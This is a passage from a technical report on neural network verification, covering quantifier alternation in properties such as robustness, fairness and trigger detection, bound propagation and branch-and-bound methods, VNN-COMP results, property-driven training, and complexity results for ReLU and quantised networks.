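These properties are more natural for records about people than for pixels. Regulators require monotonicity in credit scoring, meaning that a risk score must not fall when a risk factor rises. In a fairness property, the coordinate that changes is a protected attribute such as gender. Wurm shows that existing solvers can decide all three properties, with the same worst-case complexity as robustness, once a front-end has duplicated the network and added constraints relating the copies' inputs.

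None of the three needs a confidence condition, because a network that ignores the changing coordinate satisfies them exactly. The condition is needed again if the other coordinates may also vary by epsilon, as in the fairness property of Athavale and colleagues, because even a network that ignores gender then has pairs of inputs on either side of a label boundary. Athavale and colleagues proved that the credit network was fair with respect to gender and age for confidence above 0.5, in about 10 seconds each. For a network that predicts reoffending, they found a pair that differed in ethnicity and received different labels, one of them with confidence 0.969. They could prove fairness only above 0.999, which took almost three hours.

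Wurm considers exact non-interference too strict for trained networks, since any correlation between the secret and the training data will break it. Wurm argues that users want a version that tolerates small differences, but his formulation of it adds a quantifier alternation. Replacing "the scores are equal" with "the scores differ by at most delta" is simpler and keeps the single universal block.

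### What a proof over the pixel box says about photographs

Someone may have altered a photograph by up to epsilon per pixel before it reached the network. If the network's confidence in the received image exceeds the threshold proved over the whole pixel box, the network would have given the original the same label, because the original lies within epsilon of the received image. The user can check the confidence against the threshold as each image arrives. The symmetric version guarantees only that the network would not have confidently given the original a different label, which suits systems that send every low-confidence image to a person. Neither version guarantees that the label is correct.

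The weakness is that the least realistic images in the box can determine the threshold. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen acknowledge that their property covers meaningless noise. In one of their tests, the perturbation blacked out a 9 by 9 square near the centre of an MNIST image. Among 70,000 dataset images, the most confident one whose label changed had, on average over pairs of labels, 19% of the highest possible confidence. Over the whole pixel box, the figure was 72%. Images outside the dataset therefore raise the threshold, and a user who cares only about digits has to accept a much higher one than the digits seem to need.

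The threshold can exceed the network's confidence on every real image. For the same 100-neuron network with epsilon = 0.1 on every pixel, the threshold was about 80% of the highest possible confidence, while the most confident dataset images reached 73% on average. That proof covers few dataset images, if any. With epsilon = 0.05, the threshold fell to about 58%, so some digits are still above it. Across all the experiments, the upper end of the threshold averaged 0.9 times the highest confidence in the dataset, so a typical proof covered only the most confident images.

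Restricting the range to realistic images should lower the threshold. *Specifying Global Robustness using Generative Models* (Fijalkow, 2019) defines global robustness over images that a generative model produces. The confidence condition is usually still needed, because a continuous generator with a connected input space produces a connected set of images. If the classifier gives two different labels within that set, one can move from one label to the other through generated images alone, so the plain property fails again.

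## How verifiers decide a single kind of quantifier

Every query so far, including those with two network copies, checks whether some input meets a list of constraints. A verifier returns "sat" when it finds such an input. To return "unsat", it needs an argument that covers the whole input range at once, and most of the research effort goes into finding such arguments. These methods rely on the query having a single quantifier block, which is the first computational reason tools reject mixed properties.

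### Bounding the output

A verifier can prove a forall property by computing an over-approximation, which is a range that contains every score the permitted images can produce and possibly others. If every score in that range satisfies the condition, the scores of every permitted image do too. Bound propagation computes the range layer by layer, from the pixels to the output.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, keeps a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. Here is the calculation for the edge detector around the grey image (0.5, 0.5), which is "flat":

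```
                   epsilon = 0.1     epsilon = 0.2
x1 and x2           0.4 to  0.6       0.3 to 0.7
x1 - x2            -0.2 to  0.2      -0.4 to 0.4
ReLU(x1 - x2)       0   to  0.2       0   to 0.4
ReLU(x2 - x1)       0   to  0.2       0   to 0.4
score              -0.5 to -0.1      -0.5 to 0.3
```

At epsilon = 0.1, no permitted image can score above -0.1, so the answer is always "flat". At epsilon = 0.2, the upper bound is 0.3, which does not prove the property because a score of 0.3 would mean "edge". The property still holds, because the pixels differ by at most 0.4 and the highest score is really -0.1. The bound is too high because the calculation added the two ReLUs as if both could equal 0.4 at once, but one can reach 0.4 only when x1 is the brighter pixel, and the other only when x2 is.

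Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by bounding each neuron with a linear function of the pixels. When z lies between -0.4 and 0.4, the graph of ReLU(z) stays on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, which is 0.5z + 0.2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

```
ReLU(x1 - x2)  <=  0.5 (x1 - x2) + 0.2
ReLU(x2 - x1)  <=  0.5 (x2 - x1) + 0.2
their sum      <=  0.4
```

The pixel terms cancel, so the score is at most -0.1 and the proof succeeds. The bound is exact only because the network is simple. In a deeper network, the gap between each ReLU and its line carries over into the next layer, and the final bounds can be very loose.

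Any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 can serve as a lower bound for ReLU, because it stays on or below the function. Suppose x1 - x2 lies between -0.2 and 0.4. The lower bound on the score is -0.7 with slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, but equal slopes raise it to -0.5, the true minimum. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses gradient steps to look for the slopes that give the tightest bounds, and the "α" in its name refers to this optimisation.

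### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases and bounds each one separately. For the interval calculation at epsilon = 0.2, one split on the sign of x1 - x2 is enough. If x1 >= x2, the first ReLU is between 0 and 0.4 and the second is 0, so the score is at most -0.1. By symmetry, the same bound holds in the other case. The two cases cover every permitted image, so the forall property holds.

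Splitting can also lead to a counterexample. At epsilon = 0.3, the score in the case x1 >= x2 is x1 - x2 - 0.5, which reaches 0.1 at (0.8, 0.2). The network classifies this permitted image as "edge", so the property is false. Once a verifier has fixed the sign of every ReLU's input, a ReLU network is linear, and a linear-programming solver can find a counterexample or rule one out. Splitting therefore always reaches an answer given enough time, but n undecided ReLUs can produce up to 2^n cases.

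A verifier can also split the pixel ranges. Halving both ranges at epsilon = 0.2 gives four squares, and interval bounds prove "flat" on each. Halving only one range isn't enough, because the upper bound on each half is still 0.1. Halving every pixel range of an MNIST image would give 2^784 boxes, so this split suits networks with few inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe the verifier PyRAT as splitting inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks.

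The number of undecided ReLUs depends on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. One competition benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more undecided ReLUs. This makes the proof harder without changing the property or the correct answer.

### Exact encodings

A verifier can also describe the network exactly and hand the description to an optimisation solver, as VHAGaR does with mixed-integer programs. For the first ReLU at epsilon = 0.2, with input z = x1 - x2, output y and on-off variable a, the constraints are:

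```
y >= 0           y >= z
y <= 0.4 a       y <= z + 0.4 (1 - a)
a = 0 or a = 1
```

If a is 1, the constraints force y to equal z, and if a is 0, they force y to be 0. A solver that maximises the score under these constraints gets the exact answer, -0.1. The two values of 0.4 come from the interval calculation, and tighter bounds generally shorten the search. Solvers usually start by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives the same upper bound as before, y <= 0.5z + 0.2. The exact method therefore begins with the same approximation as linear bound propagation and then splits into cases, much as branch and bound does.

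Marabou follows the design of SMT solvers. It looks for values that satisfy all the linear constraints, measures how far they are from satisfying the ReLUs, and tries to reduce that violation to zero. If it gets stuck, it splits a ReLU into its two cases. When NeuralSAT finds that a combination of cases is impossible, it records the reason and skips other combinations that would fail in the same way, a technique also borrowed from SMT solvers.

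### How the current tools compare

Thirteen tools took part in VNN-COMP 2026. The table shows the top four and a deliberately basic tool, with their places in the regular track and how many of the track's 3,373 instances each reported as sat or unsat. The 2025 places come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

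| Tool | 2025 | 2026 | Main method | sat | unsat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN | 1st | 1st | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,182 | 1,982 |
| Vibecheck | – | 2nd | Several kinds of bounds, mixed-integer programming, branch and bound | 1,161 | 1,947 |
| PyRAT | 3rd | 3rd | Zonotopes (shapes that track how neurons vary together), branch and bound | 1,093 | 1,586 |
| NeuralSAT | 2nd | 4th | SMT-style search with bounds | 998 | 1,639 |
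| SuperSimple | – | 9th | Gradient attack, then linear bounds without splitting | 1,007 | 544 |

Marabou, the verifier that Vehicle runs, came second in 2023 but did not enter in 2025 or 2026.

The competition also counted incorrect results and missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94, α,β-CROWN had one, and Vibecheck and PyRAT had none. To catch wrong "unsat" answers, one benchmark includes planted counterexamples that gradient attacks have trouble finding. Marabou can write a proof of an "unsat" answer for a separate program to check. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of this kind as a long-term goal for the competition.

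Even with a single quantifier, proofs can take a long time. Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers whose training was meant to make them provably robust. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 robustness queries. On one wide CIFAR-10 network, it ran out of time on 14% of the images.

### What proves a forall and what proves an exists

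SuperSimple reported 85% as many sat answers as α,β-CROWN, but only 27% as many unsat answers. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple entered 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN entered 24. Still, it suggests that a simple search finds most of the counterexamples that the best tool finds, but that most proofs need more than one pass of computing bounds.

Proving a forall and proving an exists require opposite kinds of approximation. An over-approximation can prove a forall because it contains every score a permitted image can get, but it cannot prove an exists because some of the scores it contains may not occur. At epsilon = 0.2, the interval from -0.5 to 0.3 contains 0.2, but no permitted image scores 0.2. It would be wrong to conclude from the interval that some permitted image is an edge.

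To prove an existential property, a verifier needs a concrete witness or an under-approximation, which is a set containing only scores the network can produce. For example, the image (0.5, 0.5) scores -0.5 and (0.7, 0.3) scores -0.1. The score changes continuously between the two images, so each score in between comes from some permitted image, and the interval [-0.5, -0.1] is an under-approximation.

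An under-approximation cannot prove a forall, since it may miss an input that violates the property. For example, the competition tool SobolBox samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

| | Proves a forall | Refutes a forall | Proves an exists | Refutes an exists |
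| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-approximation | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Witness or under-approximation | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An exact set of outputs would serve both purposes. The verifier NNV can compute one for some ReLU networks, but the set can split into a very large number of pieces. NNV therefore starts with over-approximations, which take less computation, and uses the exact method only where possible.

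### Why the methods fail on a mixture

A mixed property needs both kinds of evidence. One example is the earlier claim that every image has a perturbation of at most 0.25 per pixel that makes it "flat". A verifier can easily find a witness for one image, but a region contains infinitely many images, and each may need a different witness. Bounding the score over all images and perturbations together doesn't help, because the resulting range doesn't show which perturbation goes with which image.

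In the reverse order, "exists d . forall x", checking one candidate perturbation d is an ordinary forall query, so confirming it may take hours of branch and bound. If the candidate fails, infinitely many others remain.

Branch and bound also loses its freedom to split. With only foralls, a verifier may divide the range of any variable and prove the parts separately. With only exists, it may divide any range and search the parts separately. In a mixture, this is safe only for variables in the outermost block:

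- For "forall x . exists d", suppose the verifier splits the perturbations into those that darken the first pixel and the rest. Neither half works for every image, because (1, 0) needs its first pixel darkened and (0, 1) needs it brightened. The property is true, but it is false on each half.
- For "exists d . forall x", suppose the verifier splits the images into those with x1 >= x2 and the rest. The perturbation (-0.25, 0.25) makes every image in the first part "flat", and (0.25, -0.25) does the same for the second. Each part has a suitable perturbation, but no single perturbation works for both, so the property is false.

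A verifier that accepted mixed properties but kept its usual splitting rule could therefore wrongly report that a property holds or that it fails. Supporting these properties correctly requires a different search procedure.

### General-purpose SMT solvers

An SMT solver that supports quantifiers, such as Z3, can accept the mixed formula as it stands, but scale is an obstacle. *QNNVerifier* (2021) describes a tool that verifies networks with general-purpose SMT solvers, and compares four solvers on small to medium networks. Yices was considerably faster than the others, while Z3 had trouble completing most of the runs. The largest network tested came from the ACAS Xu aircraft system and had five inputs.

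General-purpose solvers did better on ACAS Xu, where the tool was faster than the version of Marabou then available. But these were robustness benchmarks, which need only one kind of quantifier, and the weakest of the four solvers was the one documented as supporting mixed quantifiers. The results are also five years old, so they are a poor guide to current speeds. They give no reason to expect a solver to handle a forall-exists property of an image classifier just because its input language allows one.

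### Quantifiers as training losses

A specification can also guide training, and there each quantifier becomes a search. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs are. Flinkow, Casadio and colleagues (2025), in *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning*, add a second loss that measures how badly the network violates a property. For robustness, the objective is roughly:

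```
choose the weights that minimise the average, over training images x, of

  prediction loss  +  lambda * (max over permitted d of property loss at x + d)
```

Lambda sets how much the property counts. The maximum stands for the forall, because if the worst perturbation causes no violation, no perturbation does. Training approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and returns them to the permitted range whenever they leave it.

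Suppose the edge detector's threshold of 0.5 becomes a trainable number b, and (0.9, 0.1) should stay an "edge" at epsilon = 0.2. Let the property loss be the amount by which the score falls below 0. The worst perturbation gives a score of 0.4 - b, so the loss is 0.1 at b = 0.5, and training lowers b until the loss reaches 0 at b = 0.4. If the grey image (0.5, 0.5) must also stay "flat" at the same epsilon, b has to be at least 0.4, but the edge image needs b below 0.4. No classifier can meet both requirements, because (0.7, 0.3) is within 0.2 of both images. Vehicle's *Property-Driven Training* similarly warns that training on random samples around each image can give the same point two labels where the regions overlap.

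A differentiable logic is a set of rules for turning a whole property into a loss. Vehicle's *Differentiable Logics* includes a simple example in which 0 means true and larger numbers mean a worse violation:

```
a <= b     becomes   max(0, a - b)
P and Q    becomes   loss of P + loss of Q
P or Q     becomes   loss of P * loss of Q
```

The sum is 0 only if both losses are 0, and the product is 0 if either is. This logic translates `<` the same way as `<=`, so ties are a problem here too. At b = 0.4, the loss in the example above is 0, but the property is false because the worst image is a tie, which counts as "flat".

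Quantifiers are harder to translate than "and" and "or", and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls finding a suitable treatment an open problem. Gödel logic, which gives larger numbers to truer statements, interprets forall as the lowest truth value the statement takes over the range and exists as the highest. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) notes the drawback that only one input then affects the weights during training. If the rule is that all ravens are black, a single raven covered in red paint determines the whole update. Matteo Capucci proposes replacing the lowest and highest values with a kind of average, so that more inputs contribute.

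Vehicle uses a separate component, the sampler, to handle quantifiers over infinite ranges, which its differentiable logics do not define. According to Vehicle's *Training with a specification*, the default sampler uses ten samples and five gradient steps, and a setting determines whether it looks for a large or a small loss. A forall requires the largest loss, and an exists requires the smallest.

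*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (2026) calls a logic sound if a low loss guarantees that the network satisfies the specification. A gradient search undermines this guarantee for a forall, even when the rest of the translation is sound, because it may miss the worst input. For example, at epsilon = 0.3, the original edge detector classifies (0.5, 0.5) as "flat" but not (0.8, 0.2), which changes each pixel by 0.3. A search that starts at (0.5, 0.5) won't find this counterexample. Both ReLUs have input 0 there, where training software usually sets the slope to 0, so the search never moves. Starting from random points fixes this case but doesn't guarantee that the search finds the worst input in general.

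Some training methods use bound propagation instead, replacing the worst loss found with an upper bound on the loss. A low bound guarantees that the true worst loss is also low, but this approach can penalise networks that already satisfy the property. For instance, interval bounds would penalise the edge detector at (0.5, 0.5) with epsilon = 0.2, even though it is robust there.

A gradient search can miss violations, so the trained network still needs verification. In *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification*, Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues (2026) trained networks with seven differentiable logics and then checked the same properties with Marabou. With their own logic, Marabou proved robustness in an average of 46% of the checks on MNIST and 23% of those on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. An older logic, DL2, reached at most about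 10%, and the remaining logics stayed at 0%. The results varied widely between runs.

A mixed property turns the single search into a search inside a search. If the loss is simply the score, so that 0 or less means "flat", the two orders from the start become:

```
forall x . exists d     max over x of (min over d of s(x + d))  =  0
exists d . forall x     min over d of (max over x of s(x + d))  =  0.5
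```

Here x ranges over all valid images and d over perturbations of at most 0.25 per pixel. The first value is 0, so the property only just holds, while the second is 0.5, so it fails. Training would add a third level, minimisation over the weights.

With ten samples and five steps, one search takes about 50 gradient calculations, so a search nested inside another takes about 2,500 for each training image. Nesting also makes the result harder to interpret. An incomplete search underestimates the largest loss and overestimates the smallest, so when one search is nested in the other, the errors have opposite signs and the final number is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true loss.

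Training can tolerate such errors better than verification, because an inaccurate loss may still improve the weights. The framework from 2025 nevertheless allows only one forall in front of a quantifier-free condition. Vehicle's older manual applied its ban on mixed quantifiers to training as well. The current manual lists full support for training but doesn't explain how the sampler would run a nested search.

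## What alternating quantifiers cost

Current verification methods need a query with a single quantifier block, though a better method might not. Complexity theory gives a second reason for rejecting mixed properties, and it applies to every possible method. It measures how the time needed to answer a question grows with the question's length, which here includes both the network's weights and the property. The measure is based on the worst case, so a property is hard if it is very hard to check for even one family of networks.

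### One block: NP and co-NP

In this theory, a problem is a yes-or-no question with many instances. It belongs to the class P if some program answers every instance in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the instance's length. It belongs to NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time.

The question "Does some permitted image change the label?" is in NP. For the edge detector's image (0.9, 0.1) at epsilon = 0.2, the answer is yes, and the image (0.7, 0.3) is a certificate. Pixels are real numbers, so a proof that uses images as certificates must also show that some counterexample has few enough digits to write down. The standard proof, which Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) recall in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, avoids this by using an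 activation pattern as the certificate. The pattern lists which ReLUs are active, so it picks out one of the cases that branch and bound might have to try. Checking that case takes a single linear program, solvable in polynomial time.

The class co-NP contains the problems in which every "no" answer, rather than every "yes", has a short certificate. Robustness is in co-NP because a counterexample proves that the answer is "no". No known certificate for "yes" is always short, and unless NP and co-NP are the same class, no proof format, including Marabou's, can keep all proofs of robustness short.

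A problem in NP is NP-complete if one can translate every other NP problem into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time program for one NP-complete problem would therefore give us one for every NP problem, and P would equal NP. The classic example is 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to variables satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or negated variables with "or".

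Bollig translates 3SAT into a query about a ReLU network with one input per variable. The inputs can take any real value, so the translation has to force each of them to be 0 or 1. It does so with a small piece of network:

```
ReLU(r - 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 - r) - 0.5
```

This is the edge detector with its second pixel fixed at 0.5. The score is 0 only when r is 0 or 1, so a query that requires a score of 0 restricts r to those two values. A second piece, 1 - ReLU(1 - r1 - r2 - r3), is 1 if at least one of its three inputs is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. Summing these pieces over all clauses gives the number of satisfied clauses, and the query is whether all of them can be satisfied at once. A fast verifier could therefore solve 3SAT quickly. The ReLUs are essential because without them the network is linear and the query is an ordinary linear program.

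### Two blocks: the second level

Certificates in NP correspond to an "exists", and those in co-NP to a "forall". The polynomial hierarchy extends this pattern, with NP and co-NP as its first level. A problem is in Σ2 if its answer is "yes" exactly when there exists a short string x such that, for every short string y, a polynomial-time check succeeds. In Π2, the "forall" comes first. Σ3 and Π3 have three alternating blocks of quantifiers, and so on.

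Σ2 problems can also be described as those a program could solve by guessing a value for the outer "exists" and then using an ideal verifier, which always returns an answer immediately, to check the inner "forall". For "one perturbation fools every image", the program would guess the perturbation and use the verifier to check whether it works on all images.

Each level of the polynomial hierarchy contains the ones below it, but nobody has proved that any two levels differ. If P equals NP, the whole hierarchy equals P. More generally, if two neighbouring levels are equal, every higher level equals them too. Most researchers expect no such collapse, and claims that a mixed property is harder to verify than robustness depend on that assumption.

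### From a network to a formula

To place a property of images in this hierarchy, Wurm turns the network into a formula of linear real arithmetic. For the edge detector, with a and b as the outputs of the two ReLUs, the formula is:

```
G(x1, x2, a, b, s) =
      ((x1 - x2 <= 0 and a = 0) or (x1 - x2 >= 0 and a = x1 - x2))
  and ((x2 - x1 <= 0 and b = 0) or (x2 - x1 >= 0 and b = x2 - x1))
  and s = a + b - 0.5
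```

G is true when a, b and s are the values the network computes from x1 and x2. It has no quantifiers and one line per neuron, each with at most two cases, so its length grows linearly with the size of the network. One could eliminate a and b and describe the score in terms of the pixels alone, but for a large network that description might list exponentially many cases.

The variables a, b and s need quantifiers in the finished property, which looks as if it could add an alternation. It doesn't, because each image x determines their values completely. "The classifier answers 'flat' on x" therefore has two equivalent forms:

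```
exists a b s .  G(x, a, b, s) and s <= 0
forall a b s .  G(x, a, b, s)  =>  s <= 0
```

The writer can choose the form that matches the quantifier already there. Take the earlier property that every image has a perturbation of at most 0.25 per pixel that makes it "flat". The network runs on x + d, and d belongs to an exists, so the neuron values join that block:

```
forall x1 x2 . exists d1 d2 a b s .
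  x valid  =>  (d within 0.25 and G(x + d, a, b, s) and s <= 0)
```

The prefix still has two blocks. The other form would have given it three, making the property seem one level harder than it is. If the condition also uses the label of the original image, the property needs a second copy of the network, but the neuron values in that copy depend only on x and go in the universal block. Deeper networks and more copies therefore lengthen the blocks without adding new ones.

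The last step is a theorem from Eduardo Sontag's *Real addition and the polynomial hierarchy* (1985). Deciding the truth of linear real arithmetic sentences with k quantifier blocks (k - 1 alternations) is complete for level k of the hierarchy. Sentences with k blocks of real-valued variables are therefore no harder to decide, up to polynomial factors, than sentences with k blocks of short strings. The number of variables in a block doesn't affect the level, so a block of 784 pixels counts the same as a block of two.

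Combining the theorem with the formula gives Wurm's membership lemma, which places a ReLU network property with k quantifier blocks at level k or below. The lemma requires that the activation functions be piecewise linear with rational coefficients and that the quantified variables enter the network linearly, as a perturbation does when it is added to a pixel. The argument with activation patterns is the case k = 1.

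The lemma gives only an upper limit on difficulty. A particular property with two blocks may still be easy, because it may use only easy sentences from its level. Proving that a property is hard requires a separate translation for that property.

### Every mixed property has an answer

Problems at the second level are hard but still solvable. Bollig's logic for ReLU networks allows quantifiers in any order, and he proves that it is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any given sentence is true. One of his exercises is to express surjectivity, which Vehicle's compiler rejects, as a sentence in this logic.

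Bollig's algorithm represents each real number as an infinite string of binary digits and builds an automaton that reads the strings for all variables in parallel, one track per variable. It handles "exists" by deleting the quantified variable's track, and "not" by replacing the automaton with its complement, which accepts exactly the strings the original rejects. Since "forall" is equivalent to "not exists not", alternating quantifiers make the algorithm switch repeatedly between deleting tracks and taking complements. Bollig notes that these two steps together can enlarge the automaton exponentially.

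Better bounds for the full logic are much older. In *A Decision Procedure for the First Order Theory of Real Addition*, Ferrante and Rackoff (1975) gave a method that eliminates quantifiers one at a time and takes at most doubly exponential time in the length of the sentence. They also proved that restricting each quantifier to a suitable finite set of rational numbers doesn't change whether the sentence is true. In principle, every quantifier over an infinite set in this report could therefore range over a finite one, although the finite sets are far too large to write out. Trying their elements one at a time needs only exponential memory. *On Time-Space Classes and Their Relation to the Theory of Real Addition* (1978), an MIT thesis, shows that no method can do fundamentally better, because each needs exponential memory or exponential time on some sentences.

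Those bounds apply when the number of alternations can grow with the sentence. The image properties here have two quantifier blocks, and polynomial memory is enough for any fixed number of blocks.

Whether the logic is decidable can depend on the activation functions. Bollig shows that if the networks may also use the sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, the logic is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with multiplication and the exponential function is decidable. Alfred Tarski asked whether that arithmetic is decidable, and Bollig describes the question as unresolved.

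### Where the image properties lie

All of the results in this table come from Wurm or from earlier work that he cites, and they apply to ReLU networks.

| Property | Prefix | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local robustness of one image | forall d | co-NP-complete |
| Monotonicity, counterfactual fairness, non-interference | forall x . forall x' | co-NP-complete |
| Any two images with outputs in a given region are close together | forall x . forall x' | co-NP-complete |
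| One trigger with pixels from a finite alphabet works on all images | exists t . forall x | Σ2-complete |
| One trigger with real-valued pixels works on all images | exists t . forall x | In Σ2; Wurm lists hardness as open |
| Every image can be fooled | forall x . exists d | In Π2; hardness open |
| Every output on one set of images has a close match on another set, and the reverse | forall x . exists x' | In Π2; Wurm conjectures that it is complete |

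The property in the third row concerns privacy. If it holds, an output in the region reveals roughly which image produced it. Wurm proves that the complexity of checking this property is the same whether the distance between images is the largest pixel change, the sum of the changes or the Euclidean length. Euclidean length involves squares, which are not part of linear arithmetic, but the result still holds because there is only one such constraint and it is convex. The largest distance over a region with flat sides therefore occurs at a corner, and corners have short descriptions.

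The last row is Wurm's tolerant version of non-interference, which requires that someone who sees only the outputs can barely tell two populations apart. The exact version is easier to check but too strict. Wurm considers closing the gap between the two versions the most useful open problem in this area.

"Every image can be fooled" is the negation of "some image is robust". Successful attacks on all of a thousand test images are evidence that every image can be fooled, but proving this for a continuous range of images requires alternating quantifiers. Wurm infers that certifying a lack of robustness everywhere is harder than certifying robustness at one image. Since the property's hardness is still an open question, the table supports only the weaker claim that nobody has found a way to bring it down to the first level.

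### Why triggers are harder than robustness

Of the results in the table, only the trigger result proves that a mixed property of images is hard. An instance consists of a network, a patch of pixels, a finite list of values those pixels may take, a range of images and a target label. The question is whether the patch can be filled with listed values so that the network outputs the target label for every image in the range.

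The problem is in Σ2 because one can guess the filling and then use a verifier to check whether all images that carry it get the target label. To prove hardness, Wurm starts from a known Σ2-complete problem, which is to decide whether there is a u such that a given condition holds for every v, where u and v consist of true-or-false variables. He negates the condition, writes the result as clauses and builds a network that counts how many clauses its input satisfies. The patch pixels stand for u and the other pixels stand for v. If there are m clauses, the network assigns the target label when the count is below m - 0.5, which means that at least one clause fails.

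Take the question "is there a u such that, for every v, u equals v?" The answer is no. The negated condition is that u and v differ:

```
(u or v) and (not u or not v)
```

On black and white pixels, this network is an edge detector whose target label is "flat". The count is 2 on the images (0, 1) and (1, 0), and 1 on (0, 0) and (1, 1). The target label requires a count below 1.5. A black patch, u = 0, fails when v = 1, and a white patch, u = 1, fails when v = 0, so no trigger exists and the two answers agree.

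The answer becomes yes if the condition is "u or v" instead. The negation of this condition has the clauses "not u" and "not v". A white patch (u = 1) makes the first clause fail whatever v is, so the count never exceeds 1 and the patch is a trigger.

A patch is a trigger exactly when the matching choice of u leaves no v that satisfies every clause. Allowing the other pixels to be grey doesn't change this, because rounding them to black or white never reduces the number of satisfied clauses. The construction takes linear time, so a fast trigger detector could be used to solve every problem in Σ2 quickly.

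Querying a robustness verifier many times can't fill this gap efficiently unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. On some networks, every complete method would need more than polynomially many queries, or more than polynomial work between them. Suppose instead that a program could decide trigger detection in polynomial time with an ideal robustness verifier, even if it chose each query after seeing the previous answers. The same program could then decide every problem in Σ2, and the hierarchy would collapse to the class of problems that polynomial-time programs can solve with such a verifier.

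Trying every patch is a complete method, but it takes a lot of computation. A 3 by 3 patch with 256 brightness levels has 256^9 fillings, or about 5 × 10^21. The list is finite but far too long for a compiler to write out, as it can with a list of ten labels.

The theorem, however, concerns patches that grow with the network. A 3 by 3 patch whose pixels are only black or white has 512 fillings, so 512 queries are enough for a network of any size. If the property covers only the images in a dataset, the inner forall ranges over a finite set and the problem is in NP again.

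### Grey triggers

The reduction breaks if patch pixels can take any real value. In the network for "u and v differ", the clause counter gives the literal "u" the value 2(u - 0.5) and the literal "not u" the value 2(0.5 - u), both clipped to [0, 1]. At u = 0.5, both values are 0, so neither literal is true. The count is at most 1 for every v, and the network always assigns the target label. A trigger now exists even though the answer to the original question is no. Wurm proves the same point with a single clause, "u or not u or u".

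The edge detector behaves this way. Let the first pixel be the patch and "flat" the target label. A patch value of 0.5 is a trigger, because no valid second pixel differs from it by more than 0.5. Black and white both fail, as do the other 254 levels in an ordinary image file. Even the two levels closest to 0.5 fail, since level 127 differs from white by 128 levels and level 128 differs from black by 128, just above the threshold of 127.5. The network therefore has a trigger in the real-valued problem, but no image file can contain one. Wurm suggests that this may explain the false alarms of methods that search for triggers with gradients, since they usually treat pixels as continuous.

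This translation fails, but that doesn't show that the real-valued problem is easier. Cucker and Koiran (1994) proved in *Computing over the reals with addition and order* that in a linear model of computation, quantifying over the reals and quantifying over {0, 1} are equivalent. This equivalence is between whole classes of problems, and the formula can change along with the range, so a different network might repair the reduction.

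One candidate is a network that penalises grey patches. It adds to the clause count 6m times the total distance of the patch pixels from their nearest values in {0, 1}, which takes a few ReLUs per pixel. A black and white patch has no penalty. Rounding a grey patch to black and white can raise the clause count, but by no more than the penalty, because a pixel appears in at most 3m places and each literal changes at most twice as fast as its pixel. A grey patch that still works as a trigger therefore rounds to a black and white one that also works. In the example with two clauses, the patch 0.5 has a penalty of 6 and no longer produces the target label. Wurm remarks that a hardness proof would have to rule out the grey patch, and this penalty appears to do so. If the argument is right, the real-valued problem is Σ2-complete as well.

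### Numbers with a fixed width

Deployed networks compute with numbers of limited width, many with as few as 8 bits. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, proved that verifying such a network can be PSPACE-hard. PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory, contains the entire polynomial hierarchy. This seems to imply that rounding makes even a single existential quantifier harder than any fixed number of alternations over the reals.

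The proof packs alternating quantifiers into very wide numbers. Consider the true statement "for every bit a there exists a bit b that differs from a". There are two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, so the translation uses numbers that are two bits wide:

```
a = 01                 the value of a in each of the two cases
b = ??                 the chosen answer in each case, an input of the network
a xor b = 11           the answer is right in every case
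```

The query is only whether a satisfying input b exists, and b = 10 is one. Its two bits form a table with an answer for each value of the universally quantified bit. With k universally quantified bits, the table has 2^k entries, so the numbers need 2^k bits. For k = 30 that is over a billion bits per number, but the instance only needs to include the width, 1073741824, which takes ten digits to write.

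Alsmann and colleagues write that people have widely misread this result as a statement about quantisation. They separate the conditions and obtain these classes for the question "does some permitted input produce an output in a given region?":

| Arithmetic | Linear constraints | Constraints on individual bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights already stored in the fixed-width format | NP-complete | NP-complete |
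| Exact weights, with a fixed-point width stated as a number | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact weights, with a floating-point format stated as numbers | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard; PSPACE-complete if the exponent's width is constant |

The jump occurs only when the specification refers to individual bits and a short number specifies the width of a long register. Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to the richer specification language. Henzinger and colleagues attribute it to the network, because satisfying their bit-level constraints alone is only NP-complete. Neither explanation seems complete, because the problem with both quantised weights and bit-level constraints remains NP-complete when the width is that of a real register (first row of the table).

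Robustness queries in VNN-LIB consist of linear constraints, so their complexity class stays the same under rounding. Membership in NP is even easier to show than for real numbers, because the certificate is a fixed-width input and checking it means running the network. By the same reasoning, a property with k quantifier blocks stays at or below level k of the polynomial hierarchy. Rounding doesn't make trigger detection easy either, because Wurm's network uses only small constants and counts no larger than the number of clauses, which modest-precision formats represent exactly.

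### When the weights vary

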